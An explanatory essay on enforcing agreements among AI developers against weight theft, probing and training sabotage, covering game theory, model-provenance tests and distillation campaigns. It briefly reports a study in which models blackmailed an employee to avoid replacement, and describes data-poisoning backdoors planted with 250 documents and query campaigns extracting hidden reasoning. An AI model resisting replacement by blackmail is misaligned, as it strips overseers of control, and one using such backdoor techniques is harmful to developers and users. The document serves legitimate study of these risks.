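# Detection and Reciprocal Response as a Way to Enforce Agreements Between AI Developers

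## What it means to enforce a promise by detection and response

Detection-triggered reciprocity is a way to enforce an agreement when no court can. Each party keeps its promise until it detects a breach by the other, then withdraws its cooperation or penalizes the other in return. Trade policy has long worked partly this way. When one country raises tariffs in violation of a treaty, its partner raises tariffs in return. In artificial intelligence, the method would be used to enforce three promises among the companies that build the most capable models, or the states behind them: not to steal each other's models, not to probe them for secrets or weaknesses, and not to sabotage each other's training.

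### The parties, the promises and the missing court

Only a handful of companies matter for such an agreement. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China DeepSeek and Alibaba. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why their governments would soon be involved too. The US government already buys from these firms through military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that the companies and their government are more closely linked than they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman play at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The victim's government could therefore see a break-in by a company as an act of state, and a government that promises restraint may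 have to answer for firms it does not control.

A thief would want a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model without paying to train it. Training produces the weights. A company runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model performs better. Companies train models in separate runs, and an article in Lawfare notes that each version's weights stay relatively fixed after release. A stolen copy therefore keeps its value until newer versions overtake it. A saboteur, by contrast, has the most to gain by acting during a training run.

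Most developers sell access to their models over the internet, so a rival can probe a model by buying access and sending thousands of questions, without breaking in. The answers may show what the model can do or where its safeguards fail. The rival can also use them to train its own model, which engineers call distillation.

Two American companies could write all this into a contract, and an American court could award damages for a breach, but an American and a Chinese developer have no court that both would obey, and neither do their governments. International law binds states only to agreements they have freely accepted, a principle that Peeler (2018), in *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order*, illustrates with the 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and it has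 no police to enforce its rulings. The political scientist Robert Keohane concluded in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) that where there is no common government, cooperation cannot depend on centralized enforcement and must be achieved by means compatible with sovereignty and self-help.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model of the problem is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose developers A and B each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a promise not to steal weights. The payoffs below come from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), which used them for the game in general.

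| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by stealing whether B keeps the promise (5 against 3) or steals (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both steal and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the promise. Taking turns at exploiting each other would also give them less than 3, because the average of 5 and 0 is 2.5.

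AI companies have already faced this problem over the pace of development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all of them to pause training for six months. None did because, as another article in Lawfare explains, none could be confident that the others would follow. By the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and Axios covered the companies' situation under the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

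Whether theft of weights has the same structure depends on the parties, because each side has to rank the four outcomes in the order given above, even if their payoffs differ in size. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do, has no secret weights to steal, so it may well prefer a world in which everyone steals to one in which nobody does. If that developer made a promise about weights alone, it would give up the option to steal and gain nothing. It would want something in exchange, perhaps a promise that nobody will sabotage its training. This is a reason to negotiate the three promises together.

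When the interaction repeats, payoffs from later rounds count too. Axelrod gave each round a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, relative to the one before. The weight is less than 1 because people value later gains less and the relationship may end. A payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*).

Suppose that B plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and afterwards doing whatever A did in the round before. With *w* at 0.9, steady cooperation earns A 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Constant cheating earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14 points. With *w* at 0.3, cheating earns about 5.4 points and cooperation about 4.3. The two are equal at *w* = 1/2. A could also alternate, cheating in one round and cooperating in the next while B retaliates, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). That beats steady cooperation when *w* is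 below 2/3. So with these payoffs, tit for tat makes cooperation worthwhile for A only if the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as this one.

B could also threaten permanent retaliation, cooperating until A's first breach and never again. This is a trigger strategy, a rule to cooperate until a stated signal appears and then punish for a set time or permanently. Permanent retaliation rules out alternating, so *w* has to reach only 1/2. The drawback is that one breach ends cooperation permanently.

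Axelrod tested such rules in two computer tournaments, in which game theorists and later hobbyists entered programs to play the repeated game against each other. The first had 14 entries and the second had 62. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won both. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never cheated first, it answered cheating at once, it forgave afterwards, and its opponents could easily work out what it was doing. But he also proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy, including tit for tat, is best regardless of what the other player does. Against someone who always cheats, for example, the best reply is to cheat too.

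Much of this applies to AI only under conditions that the game assumes. First, each player learns what the other did in the last round, whereas a competent thief of model weights tries to leave no trace. Axelrod listed uncertainty about the other player's last move among the things his basic model omits, and tit for tat runs into trouble once players can misread each other. Second, neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. Third, neither knows which round will be the last. If both knew, they would cheat in that round because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Expecting that, they would cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. Keohane thought this last problem less serious than it looks, because even a little uncertainty about the other side can make reciprocity rational in a game of known length.

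The political scientist Joanne Gowa raised another objection in her review of Axelrod's book in International Organization (1986). She argued that anarchy and egoism are less pervasive among states than in the game, and that the model understates the importance of what happens inside each state. Both points apply to AI developers. American developers share a government and its courts, so the game describes them less well than it describes an American developer and a Chinese rival. Whether a victim retaliates may also depend on arguments among its own officials and executives, which the game leaves out.

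### Detection-triggered reciprocity and its neighbours

Keohane distinguished two forms of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, specified partners exchange items of equivalent value, such as a tariff cut for a tariff cut. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a whole group, exchanges need not be strictly equivalent, and cooperation depends more on norms of obligation. Peeler's example is the World Trade Organization's rule that a member must extend a trade concession to all members, whether or not each gives something back. AI developers would be practising diffuse reciprocity if a group of them warned each other of attacks without counting who warned whom.

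Detection-triggered reciprocity belongs to the specific form. A's restraint towards B depends on B's restraint towards A, and a response is directed at the party that committed the breach. It adds detection as the trigger for the response. A detected breach may not be an actual one, and an offender faces no response to a breach that nobody detects. An equivalent response is also harder to arrange than with tariffs. A country can lower a tariff again, but nobody can undo the theft of model weights, so the response has to take another form.

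Four other arrangements pursue the same ends by different means.

Good security makes an attempted breach fail, so it protects a model even from a thief who doesn't fear retaliation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorized access, release or theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the accompanying Code of Practice translates this requirement into measures such as encryption, access controls, protection against insiders and simulated attacks.

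When a third party enforces an agreement, it responds to violations in place of the victim. If one American company steals another's trade secrets, an American court can examine the evidence and then order compensation, so the victim does not have to retaliate.

Agreed verification gives the parties to an agreement information about each other's compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether others are complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China, in which both countries would declare their computing power and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Under detection-triggered reciprocity, by contrast, each side can monitor the other on its own, without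 permission. The two approaches can also be combined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which devices on AI chips would show whether a state is following agreed norms but would not force it to. The devices would improve detection, while enforcement would still depend on reciprocity. States that broke the norms could expect others to retaliate, probably by ceasing to verify and comply themselves.

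Preventive sabotage means disabling a rival's project because of what it might become, whether or not anyone broke a promise. A state might attack a data centre because it fears that the next model trained there would give its owner lasting dominance. Patell and Guest discuss the danger that such fears could drive governments to preventive action against the United States. Under the doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat of sabotage would serve as a deterrent. Preventive sabotage can be hard to tell apart from reciprocity in practice, since the same attack could serve either purpose. The difference still matters, because a developer that expects sabotage even if it behaves well has little to gain from behaving well.

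### The argument and its five premises

The case for relying on detection-triggered reciprocity comes down to this argument:

1. Victims notice breaches often enough and early enough.
2. They trace the breaches to the right party.
3. The victim can and will respond, at a cost to the offender that outweighs the offender's gain.
4. False alarms, meaning alarms when no breach took place, are rare enough not to destroy cooperation.
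5. The parties expect to go on dealing with each other.

Therefore restraint holds without a higher authority.

The rules of Axelrod's game make most of this true. There are only two players, each sees the other's last move correctly, and retaliation always hurts the other player. Between AI developers, each premise is a factual claim that can be false even if the others are true.

"Early enough" in the first premise means within the response window, the time between a breach and the point after which no response can undo its advantage. Gan's model of a pause in development, where the breach is secret progress rather than theft, shows how this window can shrink. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheat can make the same progress. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a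 halted leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months once the pause has run for two years. The mechanism is also a concern for theft, because a thief with more chips can put stolen weights to use sooner.

AI differs most from trade on the fifth premise. Patell and Guest point out that states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which assumes that the others will still have opportunities to punish a breach later. A state that expects AI to give it an unassailable lead might treat the breach that secures that lead as the last round of the game. This expectation lowers *w* even if it is wrong.

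Even if all five premises are true, they imply only that restraint can last once the parties practise it, not that it will begin. Two parties who each expect the other to cheat have every reason to go on cheating. Gan finds the same in the pause model, where mutual racing and cooperation are both stable outcomes.

### What exists in late 2026

No AI company or government has publicly exchanged the three promises with a rival. Some of the parts exist separately.

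Detection is the most developed of them. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, including distillation, through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the plan a strong first step that would need more government oversight. The arrangement is cooperation among victims, since the suspected copiers are not part of it and have made no promises to its members.

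*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* gives an example of one AI developer detecting another's conduct and responding to it. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models through its programming interface because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The proposal needs the same sequence of detection and withdrawal, but in this case a supplier was cutting off a customer, and the two companies had not promised each other restraint.

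There are also promises between companies and governments on other subjects. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments centred on independent audits and internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, classes them as self-regulation. OpenAI's charter comes closer to a promise to a rival. As quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project nears human-level AI before OpenAI does. Nobody has given OpenAI anything in return, so others have no cooperation to withdraw if it breaks this promise.

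Agreements between rival states on the development of AI are still proposals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked several by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He ranked a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible, followed by joint testing before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself as the hardest. Plan A and the chip-based guarantees have not been put into practice either.

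Most of these proposals would restrain development itself. A company could keep all three promises and still build as fast as it likes, which should make them easier to accept. But they may be harder to police, because a large training run needs a data centre full of chips that inspectors can count, while a thief can steal the trained model as a set of files.

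## Stealing weights and sabotaging training: what counts as a breach and what would reveal it

Responding to theft makes sense only if both sides agree on what theft is. Under a workable definition, a developer commits weight theft if it copies another developer's weights without permission, or if it knowingly keeps or uses a copy that someone else took without permission. An altered copy, such as one that has been trained further, still counts. Copying or using weights that the owner has published does not count, even if it breaks the licence.

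A rule that banned only copying would be simpler, but it would miss some likely cases. For example, an engineer might take a copy of developer A's weights when leaving to join developer B. The engineer was allowed to use the weights at work but not to take them away, so this is theft. B has done nothing wrong if it neither asked for the copy nor knows about it, but it breaks its promise once it learns what the files are and keeps them. An agreement would have to say whose knowledge counts as B's, because otherwise B's managers could deliberately avoid asking.

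An engineer who leaves a company with only ideas has not stolen its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this kind of know-how, which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A promise about weights is easier to define and police than one about ideas, because companies can keep weights on secured servers, while know-how also exists in documents, messages and people's heads.

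Suppose a state steals A's weights and gives them to B. If the agreement bans only copying, B has not breached it, and the state may never have agreed to it. Under the wider definition, B is in breach if it knows where the weights came from, regardless of who ordered the theft.

The hardest case is a leak, where a stranger posts A's weights on the internet and B downloads them. B is in breach, because A never agreed to the publication. But thousands of other people may have the same files, so B gains little over them and A cannot penalize them all. The parties could reasonably exempt leaked weights, or require only that B report the leak and not build on the copy. They would need to settle this in advance, or A may retaliate for something B thinks is allowed.

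### Catching a thief during the copying

The owner's first chance to detect theft is while it happens. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*), and the leading models are far larger. The owner can monitor who opens the files and how much data leaves its network. An alarm might go off when an account with no reason to read the weights opens them, or when a server sends out much more data than usual. Neither sign is conclusive. Companies themselves copy weights to the machines that serve their customers, and an employee who plans to steal the weights may be authorized to open them.

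How well this works depends on the thief. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research institute. The report identified 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer could withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against organized cybercriminals or insiders. A developer at level 5 could withstand a state that had made it a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), adds that such attackers may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

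Developers do not publish their levels. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk guessed that most leading developers were completing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. IFP, an American think tank, took a similar view in August 2026, saying that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. IFP urged US agencies to agree on guidelines for levels 4 and 5 and to build a prototype secure data centre. It cites RAND's estimate that a small proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a commercial-scale version $277–345 million.

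These judgements are about preventing theft, and a company may notice a theft it failed to prevent. But an attacker skilled enough to get past the best defences is probably also good at avoiding alarms, so the states whose thefts would matter most are the ones a company is least likely to catch in the act.

### Comparing a suspect model with the original

If the owner doesn't notice the copying when it happens, it may still detect it when the thief releases a model. A provenance test compares two models to find out whether one derives from the other. The most reliable tests compare the models' weights. Training starts from random weights, so separately trained models end up with different weights even if they give similar answers. Further training usually changes a finished model's weights only slightly, so a copy remains recognizable.

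*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turned this into a statistical test. The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the two models had started from independent random weights. It identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 published models.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that identifies a model's parent, the model it was derived from, and needs to read only 100–300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model. They tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. The tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and raised no false alarm in the other 107 comparisons. The samples are so small that, even if all the comparisons were independent, these results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of almost 3% and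 a detection rate as low as 79%. The test also didn't include makers who hid a model's origins, as a thief would. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers once thought robust.

One tool for detecting copied models gives no firm verdict when it estimates the probability of derivation at between 50% and 90%, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for having no guaranteed limit on false attributions, and offers a test that produces a set of possible relatives at a chosen error level. In an example with two true relatives among 50 candidates and an error level of 5%, the set contained both relatives 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it seldom included an unrelated model.

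Some methods give false alarms. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, tried an older test called REEF, which compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. For some early layers, REEF gave a similarity above 0.8 between two unrelated models, one from Meta's Llama 3.1 series and one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Zhang suggests that models trained on tens of trillions of words and word fragments may come to represent text in similar ways. Zhang's own test, which compares only weights, found no significant link between the two models.

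When a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders can test only the model's answers, which are weaker evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a test can miss a copy if the thief has changed the model's behaviour enough, or wrongly implicate an innocent developer if two independent models happen to answer alike. Asking more questions reduces missed copies, and requiring stronger evidence reduces false accusations. Researchers compare these methods on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 variants of seven base models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scores them partly on how many copies they catch while flagging no more than 5% of unrelated models.

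An owner can make a stolen copy easier to identify by training the model, before any theft, to give particular answers to questions that nobody else would ask. Such a marker helped to expose Llama3-V, a 2024 model that its makers had largely copied from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang, the copy's ability to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions revealed the copying. Markers can fade if the thief trains the model further.

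### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

The best-known use of a provenance test against a large company came in 2025. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei published a model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, arguing that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a model that Alibaba had already published.

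*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a simple measure of their weights. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains four large tables of numbers, called attention matrices, which help determine how the model relates the words in a text to one another. The paper calculates each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers vary. This gives four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last. The paper then puts the curves on a common scale and calculates the correlation between those of one model and those of another. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape, and one near 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

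For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group suggested that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model with a different design and then trained it further. zhangxinyue (2025) reported more evidence in TMTPost, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

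Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the applicable rules. That would account for the copyright notice, which is evidence about code, not weights. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available.

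The 0.927 figure alone would not prove that one model was built from the other, because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the same measure on a wider range of models. The measure correctly gave high scores to models with a common base. But the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of different-sized models from the same series, so the measure is a poor guide to more distant relationships.

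Zhang, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applied a more demanding test in August 2025. A model stores each word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, with one number for each of its *n* internal channels. Pangu and Qwen had 101,486 vocabulary entries in common. Zhang looked for the way of pairing Pangu's channels with Qwen's that gave the best match, and called the strength of that match *c*. For any one pairing chosen in advance, unrelated models would score around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. There are *n*! possible pairings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and the search picks the best, so Zhang estimated the p-value as at most

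*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2).

Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10^(-3,000,000). Zhang cautions that rounding errors make the true value much larger, though still extremely small. The test cannot identify which model is the original, so Zhang relied on the release dates. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, and Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

The test also linked small models that had trained on different data and shared only their random starting numbers, so a match may not prove reuse. But two companies are unlikely to share starting numbers by accident, and Zhang found similar matches in several other parts of the two models. This makes the case for reuse much stronger than HonestAGI's figure did, but it did not produce an agreed verdict. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that newspapers in several countries covered the dispute, but nobody independent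 of it could repeat the calculations.

Even if Huawei did reuse the weights, this was not weight theft as defined above, because Alibaba had published them. The dispute was about credit and honesty. Detection was about as easy as it can be, since anyone could download both models, and the accusation took only four days. Huawei still denied everything, and a victim of theft would have to decide whether to retaliate despite a similar denial.

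### A thief who never releases the model

All these tests require the suspect model's weights or at least its answers. A thief that uses a stolen model only on its own machines provides neither. A state might well do this. IFP argues that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, foreign adversaries will probably make its weights a priority target, because they could use them to automate the training of their own models. The public might then see only the new models. Their weights would not match the stolen ones, even if the thief had distilled the stolen model by training the new models on its answers.

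The owner would then have to rely on a defector, intelligence work or suspicion about a rival's sudden progress. Provenance tests mainly discourage thieves who want to sell or publish what they stole. If a state wants a model for secret research, detection depends almost entirely on noticing the copying itself.

### Sabotage and the 250 documents

Sabotage of training means deliberately damaging a rival's attempt to train a model, by corrupting the data, code or hardware or by disrupting the data centre. The saboteur may want the model to fail, to arrive late or to carry a hidden flaw. Preventive sabotage is also a breach, because the definition doesn't depend on motive, but an accident that does the same damage is not.

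Data is the most exposed of these targets, because developers collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

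The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. A poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

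A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 600 times as much. When the team poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

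The study does not show that this attack would work against a leading developer. Its largest model was small by the standards of 2026. The backdoors were simple, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages that every commercial model goes through, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They also did not try to make a model worse at its ordinary work, which is what a saboteur trying to slow a rival down would want, so the result is better evidence about hidden flaws than about ruined training runs.

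Poisoned web pages are also a poor way to sabotage one particular rival. Other developers, even the saboteur's own company, may collect the same pages, and a victim that finds the poisoned data may not be able to tell whether anyone targeted it specifically.

### Why sabotage can look like an ordinary failure

Training can go wrong without sabotage. Chips break, programmers make mistakes, and data from the web includes a lot of low-quality material. A company whose model performs worse than expected will therefore first look for a fault of its own, usually with good reason.

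The victim of a theft can compare the suspect model with its own, but a victim of sabotage has no undamaged version to compare with unless it repeats the training, which is very expensive for a leading model. Souly and colleagues could measure their backdoor easily because they knew the trigger phrase and could compare the model's answers with and without it. A victim would not know the phrase, and the model would pass ordinary tests. Even finding the cause may not prove sabotage, because a faulty line of code looks the same whether its author was careless or working for a rival.

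Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This helps only developers that keep a complete record of what went into each model. Inspection may also take a long time, and the public tools for it are so immature that IFP suggests a government office to test American AI for hidden behaviours and develop ways of preventing them.

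Physical disruption is easier to notice. When a data centre loses power or cooling, its operators know within minutes. They may still need days or weeks to find out whether the equipment failed or somebody attacked it.

### How the two breaches compare

The table below compares theft, hidden corruption and open disruption. It lists the two kinds of sabotage separately because victims notice open disruption much sooner than hidden corruption. The delays are rough judgements, not measurements.

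| | Theft of weights | Hidden corruption of training | Disruption of a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain to the offender** | A finished model, and perhaps the victim's whole lead | A rival with a weaker or less trustworthy model | A rival that falls behind schedule |
| **Can the victim undo it?** | No | Often, by retraining, once it has found the cause | Mostly, by making repairs and resuming from a saved version |
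| **Likely delay before discovery** | Hours or days if an alarm goes off; otherwise until the thief releases a model, or never | Weeks to years, or never | Minutes for the disruption; days or longer for its cause |

Theft usually offers a larger gain than sabotage. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and warns that stolen weights could quickly erase that lead. The thief would still need chips to exploit the weights, and IFP puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one. A saboteur gets no model and gains only relative to the victim, whose other competitors gain as much without taking the risk. With half a dozen leading developers, sabotage makes most sense for a party that wants to stop one particular rival, as a state afraid of another state's lead might.

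The delay matters most for theft, because the time for an effective response may pass before the owner discovers anything. Suppose a thief takes the weights of a leading American model and publishes a model based on them nine months later, the interval between Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu. A provenance test might identify the copy within days, but the thief would already have had the original for longer than the lead itself, which IFP thinks is eight months. Retaliation could still discourage the next theft, but it would come too late to protect the owner's lead.

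## Probing and copying a rival's model through its public service

Probing means querying another developer's model to learn about it or from it. It requires only an account, unlike stealing the model's weights. Suppose an engineer at developer B asks developer A's model to fix a bug. B is probing if the engineer wants to find out how good the model is at fixing bugs, or to collect its fixes as training material. If the engineer just needs the bug fixed, B is an ordinary customer.

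### From benchmarking to mass copying

Some probing is normal. Developers run standard test questions through each other's models and publish the scores beside their own, and buyers rely on the comparison. Few developers would sign an agreement that banned this benchmarking.

Safety testing is also uncontroversial when the owner invites it. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Both companies switched off some of their outer safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access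 to Claude at about the same time, it kept an exception for benchmarking and safety testing.

People disagree about uninvited safety testing. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study that used fictional office scenarios to test whether 16 models from several developers would blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Results like these are useful to the public, but they can embarrass a competitor, and if a tester finds a way around a rival's safeguards, criminals could use it too.

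Mass querying to train a competing model is the most contested way of probing or copying a rival's model, and American companies that sell model access forbid it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that using Claude to develop competing models already violates its terms of service.

### Where a promise not to probe would draw the line

These activities differ mainly in purpose, and a seller sees only the queries. In one campaign that Anthropic uncovered, a company sent Claude over twelve thousand requests, each trying a different technique to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. A safety researcher studying the same weakness could have sent the same requests. The purpose became clear only when the company used the techniques that had worked to copy the model on a large scale.

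The parties could ban training on a rival's outputs. This would cover the conduct that matters most, but the victim cannot observe the training because it takes place on the offender's own computers. A limit on the number of queries would be easier to check, but an honest business may send millions of queries, and an offender can spread its queries over many accounts.

A ban on false accounts and on evading a seller's blocks looks more workable, because the seller can detect stolen credit cards, shared payment methods and coordinated accounts. It would not cover developers that buy saved conversations from someone else. It would also restrict Chinese developers more than American ones. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer cannot benchmark Claude under its own name. An agreement would probably have to let each side test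 the other's models openly before it could treat every disguised query as a breach.

### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on the answers of another, called the teacher. In the original version of the method, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A company that sells access to its model usually returns only the text, so a rival sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and train the student to earn higher grades. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

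Distillers most want the teacher's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic hides most of this and shows customers a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports how much difference this made in a test by Anthropic. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so the summaries were less useful to copy than the full reasoning but still had value.

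### The accusations of 2025 and the report of February 2026

The dispute began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. Shortly afterwards, according to FDD, OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had taken parts of ChatGPT. In June 2025, independent experts alleged that an updated R1 drew on Google's Gemini. OpenAI repeated its accusation in February 2026 in a letter to a congressional committee on China.

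In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so few of the accounts would have stood out by volume alone.

Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. One prompt, which an ordinary user might have sent, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types, but details attached to the requests matched the public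 profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic did not publish how long it took to discover most of this activity. It detected MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A distiller collects its material over weeks, so a developer that detects it partway through can still deny it the rest. The victim of a weight theft usually can't do nearly as well, because the weights are taken all at once.

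In response, Anthropic shared technical evidence with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and tightened identity checks for the education, research and start-up accounts that distillers had exploited most. It also banned accounts, but the resellers that supply Chinese developers with access opened new ones. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

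### What the accused companies did next

In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company agreed to share what they knew about the copying through the Frontier Model Forum, though worries about antitrust law limited how much they could tell each other. The copying continued despite these efforts, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, including all three that the company had already named.

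| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | No count |
| **Alibaba** | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
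| **Xiaomi** | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| **SenseTime** | Not named | No count |

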